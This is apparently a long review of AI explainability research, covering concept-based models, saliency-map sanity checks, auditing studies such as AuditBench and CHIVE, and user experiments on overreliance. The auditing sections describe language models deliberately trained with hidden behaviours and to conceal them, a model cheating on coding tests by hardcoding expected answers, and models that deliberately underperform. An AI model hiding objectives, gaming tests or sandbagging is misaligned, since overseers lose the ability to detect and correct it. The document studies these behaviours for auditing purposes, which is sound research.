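The company's main claim is that Steerling comes within about 10% of peers trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In February, it had claimed results within range of models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. The newer claim fairly describes the average for the base models. The six peers average 57.8, and Steerling scores about 11% lower. It beats the two weakest peers and is 23% below the strongest.

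The claim doesn't hold for the instruction-tuned versions, where Steerling scores 26% below the peers' average of 45.4. The gap between base versions is still smaller when only the five peers that appear in both columns are included, with Steerling trailing by 10%. Differences in fine-tuning may explain part of the larger gap, but most people use instruction-tuned models.

Averages that include multiple-choice tests also make weaker models look better than they are, because guessing earns points. On MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge, Steerling's base model scored 46.4% and LLaMA3 scored 65.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so Steerling's margin over guessing was about half of LLaMA3's.

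These comparisons don't isolate the concept module's effect on performance. Steerling had less training than its peers, which should lower its scores. It also used different data and a different training objective from most of them. Even LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model, differs in several of these respects. Steerling could be behind because of the module, despite it, or for unrelated reasons. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module would show which.

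Some of its problems had other causes. During the main training run, its MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. The researchers traced the drop to a schedule that masked too much of the text, and they corrected the schedule in the second stage. New designs can take more work because they lack the tested settings that developers of ordinary models can copy.

### Beyond 8 billion parameters

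The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect this to fall below 1% in the largest models. That holds if the list of concepts stays the same, because the rest of the network grows faster than the module. But they also hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs 4,096 parameters to detect it and another 4,096 to represent it, so the present 33,732 concepts need about 276 million. A million concepts would need 8.2 billion, roughly as many as the whole of Steerling.

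A larger model may need a longer list of named concepts, because it can write about more subjects and make finer distinctions. If the list doesn't grow, the unnamed concepts may have to contribute more to the model's output, and the combined measure of concept contribution wouldn't show this increase.

Steerling's development shows that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. The harmful masking schedule had looked slightly better than the alternative in a trial with a smaller model. The small trials also gave no sign that the named and unnamed parts would begin to overlap late in the full training run. Both problems appeared in scaling up to 8 billion parameters, and the largest models are much bigger.

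They also do more computation between reading a question and answering it. The concept module describes only the last hidden state before each token, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the earlier layers are understandable. If a model compares an applicant's income with her debts in those layers, the module might show that "debt" was active without showing the result of the comparison or whether it was correct. The module therefore explains less of a model's reasoning when more of that reasoning happens in the earlier layers.

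Steerling's training ended with fine-tuning on example answers. Developers often then reward a model for successful results, which could teach it to use its concept scores in ways that no longer match the concepts' names if doing so improves its answers. Madsen and colleagues suggest rewarding the model for which concepts it uses as well as for what it writes. That might help, but it would also reward the model for displaying approved concepts while unnamed ones determined its answers.

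## Tests of explanation tools where the right answer is known

A post-hoc explanation can also look right when it has little to do with what the model computed. If a lender's model ignored missed payments and relied on postcodes, a tool that always highlighted missed payments would still satisfy most people who had been refused credit, because missed payments are a sensible reason to refuse someone.

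Researchers need test cases where they already know the right explanation, so that a tool can fail if its explanation is plausible but not faithful. Barez and colleagues report recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims in research on the insides of AI models. Nobody knows why most neural networks do what they do, so researchers have had to create known answers, for example by scrambling a network, using a readable model, planting a behaviour in a language model, or measuring what happens when they edit a prompt.

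### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported an early set of tests of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The researchers didn't know which pixels their networks really used, but they knew that a map that explains a network ought to change if the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. For example, in a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slopes are w₁ and w₂, so an explanation based on the slopes changes when the weights are randomized.

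"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested maps that highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It took a network trained to classify photographs and randomised its weights one block of layers at a time, starting at the output, drawing new maps after each step. Maps of the plain slope, which measures how much the output changes as each pixel changes, were altered by this. So were maps from Grad-CAM, which uses slopes at a late layer to mark whole regions of the image. Maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, hardly changed even when no learned weights were left. Someone using guided backpropagation to look for a fault in the network would therefore have seen much the same map whether or not the network had learned anything.

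In Integrated Gradients maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks had become random. The sign of each value in the map shows whether that pixel counts for or against "junco". These signs lost all correlation with the original almost immediately, which a viewer looking only at the outline would have missed.

The outline remains because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline by an average slope. If the baseline is black, every black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the slope is. A white digit on a black background therefore produces a digit-shaped map even when the slopes are random.

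Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a model or training data. The maps closely resembled this output, and the methods whose maps resembled it most were the ones that barely responded to randomisation. People tend to find a map of an object's outline convincing because the object is usually what they would have looked at themselves.

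In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures, so the network could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. If the pictures had been CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, a doctor could have taken the marked areas as a sign that the network had found the disease.

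In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. Maps of the trained and random networks would then look alike, and both could be right.

They built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and a random network's map differed from both. In another task, each picture showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's map covered only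 the relevant object, while the random network's covered both.

The reply shows that guided backpropagation does respond to what a network has learned on some tasks, although Yona and Greenfeld mostly judged the maps by eye. This finding is less useful to an auditor who has an ordinary photograph of one object in the middle. She would get a map of that object from a good network and perhaps from a useless one, so she can't use the map to work out which she has. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model, but they argue that the test is too easy to pass to show which of the remaining methods is better, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

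### A readable model as the answer key

A stricter test is to run an explanation tool on a model whose workings are already known. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this with a generalised additive model that included some pairwise terms. The model used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. Because the model's output is a sum of terms, they could calculate each feature's overall importance exactly. They then ran LIME and KernelSHAP on the same model as if it were a black box and compared the tools' feature rankings with the exact one.

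Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 25 samples, KernelSHAP scored 0.724, which means it put about 86% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. With 500 samples it scored 0.870, or about 93.5% of pairs. LIME stayed at about 0.626, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it had.

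LIME also did badly at picking out the ten most important features. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that it misidentified roughly half of them, but their overlap score of 0.45, the number of features on both top-ten lists divided by the number on either, works out to about six correct and four wrong. A lender that used this list to tell a regulator what drove its model would get about four of the ten factors wrong, and couldn't tell from LIME's output which four.

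The test may be unfair to both methods. LIME was designed to explain single cases, but the test used it to produce a ranking for the whole model. The researchers also gave it categories coded as whole numbers, which may not suit a method that fits straight lines. Some of KernelSHAP's remaining disagreement could arise because SHAP divides the effect of a pairwise term between the two features, while the model lists the pair separately. But an applicant or regulator who received only the SHAP scores would face the same ambiguity.

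The readable model was almost as accurate as the best model tested. Its AUC on the main set of features was 0.8430, while ten kinds of model, including large neural networks designed for tables, scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440. This supports Rudin's claim about tabular data. For this task, a hospital that chose an opaque model and explained it with LIME would gain at most 0.001 in AUC and lose exact explanations.

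Even an exact explanation needs a reader who knows the subject. Earlier models built on this survey often reported AUCs near 0.89. All ten models reached that level when they were also given two items, a previous diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan, and scored about 0.05 lower without them. Doctors often record such items because of the illness the model is supposed to detect. A faithful explanation would list angina as a strong factor, but a reader would need medical knowledge to see that the model was partly relying on an existing diagnosis.

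### Planted behaviours

Researchers don't understand any language model of useful size well enough to know the right answer in advance, so they plant one by training a model to behave in some odd way. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know what was planted try to find it. Marks and others ran the first such game in 2025, using a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

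Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an investigator agent and made 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Each target had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Half the targets learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents that described it. All were also trained not to disclose it, some more thoroughly than others.

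The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by Anthropic. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every target with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
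| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues a text outside any conversation; a second model writes varied openings | 58.0% |
| User messages: the target writes what a user might say; a second model sets up varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the target must continue a reply that has already begun; a second model writes varied beginnings | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
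| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time got the best results. None of the top three tools needed access to activations. However, some of them require writing the start of the model's reply, which ordinary chat services don't let customers do, so an outsider would need a developer's permission to use them.

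These success rates overstate what an agent could prove. A run can count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are false, and someone would have to check all ten. Every model tested also had a planted behaviour, so the figures don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. A regulator would need to know that before acting on a report.

Success depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. Text completion with varied prompts succeeded in over 80% of runs on targets that had learned from documents, probably because it led them to continue the kind of text they were trained on. On targets that had learned from conversations and had the more thorough training against disclosure, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools scored below ordinary chat.

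Tools that use the model's internals helped only on some targets. Averaged over five such tools, including activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and steering, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and been trained less thoroughly against disclosure. It stayed at about 34% on targets that had the same level of training against disclosure but had learned from conversations. On targets trained more thoroughly against disclosure, it fell by between three and four percentage points.

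One of the easiest targets had learned to criticise proposals for regulating AI. With ordinary chat, the agent identified this behaviour in one run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised the count to eight. It showed active features about AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. An activation oracle raised the count to 14, and two of the tools with varied prompts raised it to 15. However, this target was one of 12 the researchers had used while adjusting their tools, so the gains may be larger than they would be on a new model.

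None of the tools that use a model's internals helped with the target model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Asking the model to write users' messages worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies.

Black-box methods don't always perform best. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and others in which models that deliberately underperformed on tests could not be identified from their inputs and outputs alone.

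### From a tool's output to a correct conclusion

To measure the quality of each tool's evidence separately from the agent's success, Sheshadri and colleagues showed individual tool outputs to a language model that already knew the planted behaviour and asked whether each output pointed to that behaviour. Several tools did well on this test but didn't raise the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

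Agents often used their tools poorly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the start of a target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. The second model helped mainly by doing this work for them.

Tools could also distract the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions as it did with ordinary chat, and in half of these runs it tested ideas from the summaries, such as that the target wanted to preserve itself. Steering the target towards honesty was worse, because the target then often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed up these false confessions. A confession obtained by altering a model's activations should count as weak evidence until someone reproduces the behaviour without the alteration.

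An agent could also have the right evidence and not see what it meant. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Checking the right explanation against the evidence is much easier than thinking of it.

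Better agents may narrow this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Until then, an audit may still reach the wrong conclusion even if it uses a tool that scores well when tested on its own.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a fault from ordinary training could be more spread out. They also tested mainly one base model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) planted no behaviours. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to prompts mostly from real users, then edits the prompts to find out what causes it.

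In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain some animation code. The code contained a function that multiplies a random fraction by one number, rounds down, and adds a second number. With 10 and 2, the result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The mistake was caused by the names of the two numbers, "max" and "min", although they weren't a maximum and a minimum. When an agent renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

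CHIVE runs 10 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour in its more thorough setting. The researchers base the right answer only on the measured effect of each edit, because the agent's written explanation may be partly wrong. The claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. They discard everything in between, as well as cases where the cause was vague or the edit changed several things at once.

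They then tested whether tools that read activations help predict these effects. A predictor, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would make a difference. It did this with the conversation alone, and again with up to five uses of a tool. The table shows AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing would score 0.5.

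| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for a second target model, for more or fewer uses of each tool, and for the unfiltered claims. The researchers also had another model spend a night rewriting the instructions for each tool, but this didn't help. Several of them had helped develop activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

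The predictors used the tools' output. In one conversation, Gemma had to call a program with the name of a streaming channel. The user hadn't supplied one, so Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated program. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with a well-known name by itself and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the tool, it had noticed that the name appeared only in that default and had leaned towards the right answer.

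The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found that the descriptions explicitly stated the cause in three of the 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Weaker hints were more common, but they mostly repeated information the predictor already had from the conversation, and adding them to its estimate raised the AUC by 0.001.

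If a loan assistant refuses an applicant, such a tool might report that "nationality" and "refusal" were both active, but it would rarely show whether one caused the other.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with the clear benefit that similar tools had shown on planted behaviours. The contrast with AuditBench is smaller than they suggest, because tools that use a model's internals helped on only one of its four types of target. Still, an activation oracle raised an agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 14 in 16, while the same kind of tool did not help CHIVE's predictors.

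Their main explanation is that narrow training leaves content in the activations that the prompt doesn't account for. If a model has been trained to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can list the concepts that are active as it begins to reply and pick out any that nobody has mentioned. This works because the cause of the behaviour isn't in the prompt. In the natural cases, the cause is in the prompt, so listing active concepts adds little.

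The tasks also differed. An AuditBench agent started without knowing what was wrong and needed a suggestion to test by questioning the target. CHIVE's predictors received a specific suggestion and had to judge whether it was right, without running anything. A tool could be good at raising possibilities but poor at helping to judge whether they are right.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this justifies using the tools to explain a known behaviour. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, described only the behaviour to two older language models, and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and often in every attempt. There were only four cases, and developers had presumably chosen them for publication. The researchers accept that the tools' suggestions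 are more valuable when someone is looking for an unknown quirk, as in AuditBench.

The strength of the models may also have mattered. The predictors were among the most capable models available and already did well from the conversation alone, so a tool could add less for them than for Haiku. Neither study ran both tests with the same models and tools, so nobody yet knows how much each difference contributed.

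CHIVE didn't let predictors edit prompts or change activations, because that would amount to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The test therefore excludes activation patching and steering, and nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could have scored. The predictors' failure could mean that activations don't contain the causal link, that they contain it but present tools can't extract it, or that the predictors used the tools badly.

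The test also stands in for harder questions. Anyone who can run a model can edit the prompt and see what happens, as CHIVE does for about $2 per behaviour, not counting the cost of running the target. An auditor with that access doesn't need a prediction. Developers mostly use activation tools for questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool deserves less trust on these questions if it fails on ones whose answers can be checked. That seems right as long as the two kinds of question are similar enough, which is hard to verify.

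### Asking the model about itself

The same experiments can check what a model reports about its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave language models posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The prompt also included the user's opinion, such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole". When a model agreed with the opinion, the researchers asked the model whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. They already knew the correct answer because they had run the prompt with and without the opinion.

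Qwen3-8B answered yes every time and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B answered no every time, so neither model's replies gave any information about what had caused the answer. A loan assistant that always denied being influenced by an applicant's nationality would be just as uninformative.

Training on CHIVE's results improved the models' answers. After about 37,000 examples from other conversations, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model improved much less, answering yes in 11% of the first group and none of the second, although its underlying probabilities were better than its yes-or-no answers suggest.

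But the trained models don't seem to have relied on access to their own internals. When the researchers trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same data about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Another team found a small advantage for self-prediction in a narrower test with the same two models, and Karvonen and colleagues can't explain the difference. If an outside model can predict a model's behaviour equally well, the model's own account deserves no more weight than the outside model's.

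Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The researchers gave the explanations to other models and asked those models to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weaker models but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about which edits would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

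## Experiments with people who use explanations

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps someone do something. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output, notice its mistakes and make better decisions. Someone wrongly refused a loan instead needs help getting the decision reversed. An explanation can help with one of these tasks but not the others. For example, a loan officer who knows a model's formula can predict every score and still miss a false entry in an applicant's record.

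### Predicting a model's output

People can predict a readable model's output well if the model is small. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same prices for ordinary apartments.

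In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the two-feature formula came closest, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but they found the same result in their second experiment.

Counterfactual explanations did less well on a similar test. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI model's help. One group got no explanations, one got feature scores, one got ordinary counterfactuals that each named a single change, and one got counterfactuals that gave a range of changes, such as any floor area between 120 and 140 square metres. When participants later predicted the AI's output for new houses, no group did significantly better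 than the others.

The group that saw ranges estimated the true prices better than the group without explanations, as long as the AI's prediction was on the screen. Röber and colleagues count this as better understanding of the model. But the AI tended to be more accurate than the participants, so participants could have improved their estimates just by staying closer to its predictions. The group that saw ranges also chose more often to let the AI decide.

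With language models, the explanation is often text the model itself produces. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy changed by between −2 and +6 percentage points, depending on the type of question. Each type had only 100 questions, so a four-point gain could easily be chance. Higher confidence without clearly better accuracy is bad for accountability, because an official who feels sure that she understands a system has less reason to check it.

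### Noticing mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms, and its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula could have worked out why, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who didn't see it. People with no model gave lower estimates than either group. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

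The researchers suspect information overload. People who are busy with the numbers in a formula may not notice that the apartment itself is strange.

Professionals can miss problems too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model with charts of its curves. The researchers had tampered with the data, for instance by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a false spike in the predictions at that age.

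Only four of the 11 participants raised any doubt about the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers swapped the names of the inputs, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This group was less confident in the model, but not significantly more likely to voice suspicion or less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards calling the model ready.

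The additive model's one clear advantage was that people read its charts more accurately than SHAP's and found the work less demanding. This supports the case for readable models. The two tools explained different models, but these were about equally accurate.

### Better decisions and overreliance

Many early studies reported that explanations helped people make better decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in nearly all of these studies, the AI would have done better alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time by themselves and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations could therefore have helped just by persuading people to agree with the AI.

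Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school entrance test. Around 100 people completed each version. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. People who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI did no better, scoring 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

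The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Accepting wrong advice that one should have rejected is called overreliance. An invented example shows how it can leave the average unchanged. A model recommends approval or refusal for 100 applicants and is right about 80 of them:

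| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 |

The loan officer is equally accurate with and without explanations, but with them he lets through four more of the model's mistakes. If the lender employs him to catch them, he does his job worse with explanations.

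Explanations don't always lead to overreliance. On the book reviews, they improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors led them to trust the AI less.

Later work has combined many such experiments. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed answers. AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. Most of that came from the advice. The table shows how much explanations added when people already had the AI's advice:

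| Studies included | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature scores | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

An effect of 0.09 is small. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people without them. The weakest studies reported the largest gains, so the true effect may be closer to zero. The differences between types of explanation could be due to chance.

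The gains may be so small partly because explanations often repeat what people can already see. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations for that task contained hardly any useful information that the readers lacked. Similarly, an explanation that highlights missed payments may add little for a loan officer who has already seen them in the applicant's file.

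### Remedies for overreliance

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 1,000 people estimate every price before they learned that a model existed. People who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people who didn't. But these participants also saw their own first estimate when they made their final one, whereas earlier participants had seen their guess of the model's prediction, so either change could have helped. In a lender's office, this remedy would also use up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

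The fourth experiment warned some of its 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the model's mistakes more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The researchers could write this warning because they had designed the strange apartments. A lender would need another program to detect unusual cases, and a false entry for a missed payment may look ordinary.

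Bansal and colleagues also tested an AI that gave reasons against its own answer whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. People who doubt an answer may still be unable to work out the right one.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested a similar idea with a language model. Some people saw only the model's guess, while others also saw its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments reduced the average shift towards the guess from 1.60 to 1.07 in log-odds. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 74% instead of 83%. People who saw both arguments were also more accurate when the guess was wrong, though this analysis wasn't planned. The researchers found no evidence that people with the model's help were more accurate than the model alone.

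Feedback might teach people when to trust an explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies and compared people working with AI against whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. When people had explanations but never saw the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48.

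None of those studies varied the feedback itself, so the ones that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told their participants the right answer after every review and still found that they relied too much on the AI for the beer reviews. Lenders also get poor feedback, because they find out months later whether the people they accepted repaid, but not whether the people they refused would have.

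Some designs combine explanations with other aids. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested six aids, including questions posed by the AI, on 108 people making decisions about diabetes care. Showing the AI's confidence, explaining its advice in text and charting performance all improved accuracy. There were too few participants to show much about which aid works best.

Another proposal is to make explanations easy to verify. People have little reason to check an AI's answer if checking takes as long as doing the task themselves. A reader can compare "three missed payments, on these dates" with a bank statement in a minute, but has nothing to compare a list of feature scores with. Long explanations from language models are also hard to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) tried to find errors in a model's written reasoning, but long passages overloaded them, and they lost track when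 the reasoning branched or corrected itself. Some stopped judging the text by itself and looked up its claims in a web browser, which a source for each claim would have made easier.

### Influential training examples

Researchers have tested training-data attribution on people much less than the other two approaches. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) notes that influential training examples are harder to interpret than similar ones. It also notes that it is unclear whether influential examples help people judge a model's trustworthiness, and that user studies are still needed. The examples in Haag's analysis don't fill this gap because they show resemblance rather than influence.

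Researchers have run a few experiments. Bansal and colleagues describe one by Feng and others, in which quiz players saw influential training examples, with highlighting to connect them to the question. The AI was better than top players, so players would have scored higher by agreeing with it more often, even if the examples taught them nothing. According to *RelatIF* (2020), Zhou and others showed people influential examples alongside a model's predictions and measured how much they trusted the model. Trust is a poor substitute for any of the four measures, since people may trust a bad model.

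Influential training examples may be hard for people to use as explanations. Bansal and colleagues avoided them in their text tasks because readers would have had to work out how each example related to the text in front of them. A loan officer shown the record of a stranger who defaulted would likewise have to work out how it related to the current applicant.

### From paid volunteers to officials, doctors and applicants

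Most of these participants were members of the public doing short online tasks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid people in their first experiment a flat $2.50. Bansal and colleagues offered bonuses for accuracy, and the review tasks took 13 minutes on average. Such experiments are good at showing that one display causes different behaviour from another, because participants are randomly assigned to displays. They can also reveal problems that designers wouldn't have predicted, such as information overload.

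These experiments are much less informative about how large an effect would be at work. A doctor knows things about her patient that aren't in the model, and she may be liable for a mistake. An official may have hundreds of files to finish and a manager who asks why he overrode the system. Experience and responsibility could reduce overreliance, while time pressure could increase it. Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that technical training alone isn't enough to prevent overreliance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also warn that they tested one kind of model in one domain, and that results might differ with experts or other tasks.

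The refused applicant differs most from the participants in these experiments, who judged apartments, reviews or strangers' records and didn't have to contest a decision about themselves. She has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and she knows whether she missed the payments. Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so its small average effect doesn't show that explanations are useless to her.

Researchers could test this directly by giving people realistic refusals based on their own records, with a false entry added to half of the records, and varying the explanation. They would count how many people found the false entry, how many appealed, and how often a reviewer reversed the decision. They would also have to count appeals against correct refusals, because if an explanation led everyone to appeal, more errors would be found but no one would be better able to tell which refusals were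 wrong. Researchers would need to test the reviewers too, because an applicant's proof of an error doesn't help if the reviewer sides with the model anyway.

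## Cases from systems in use

Unlike those experiments, a documented case can show what happened when someone needed an explanation of a particular model, what they were given, and what they could do with it. We can't tell from such cases how often these things happen, because people tend to write up the ones that revealed something surprising. A hospital that examined an interpretable model and found nothing wrong would have little reason to publish that.

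### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that doctors could admit those at high risk to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

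The researchers also tried a program that learns if-then rules. Its predictions were less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A doctor who used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

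The researchers concluded that the neural networks, trained on the same records, must also have learned to treat asthma as protective. They knew several ways to remove this error, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but still judged the networks too risky for real patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have treated pregnancy as protective. The project used logistic regression instead. Its weight for asthma was wrong too, but anyone could see and change it.

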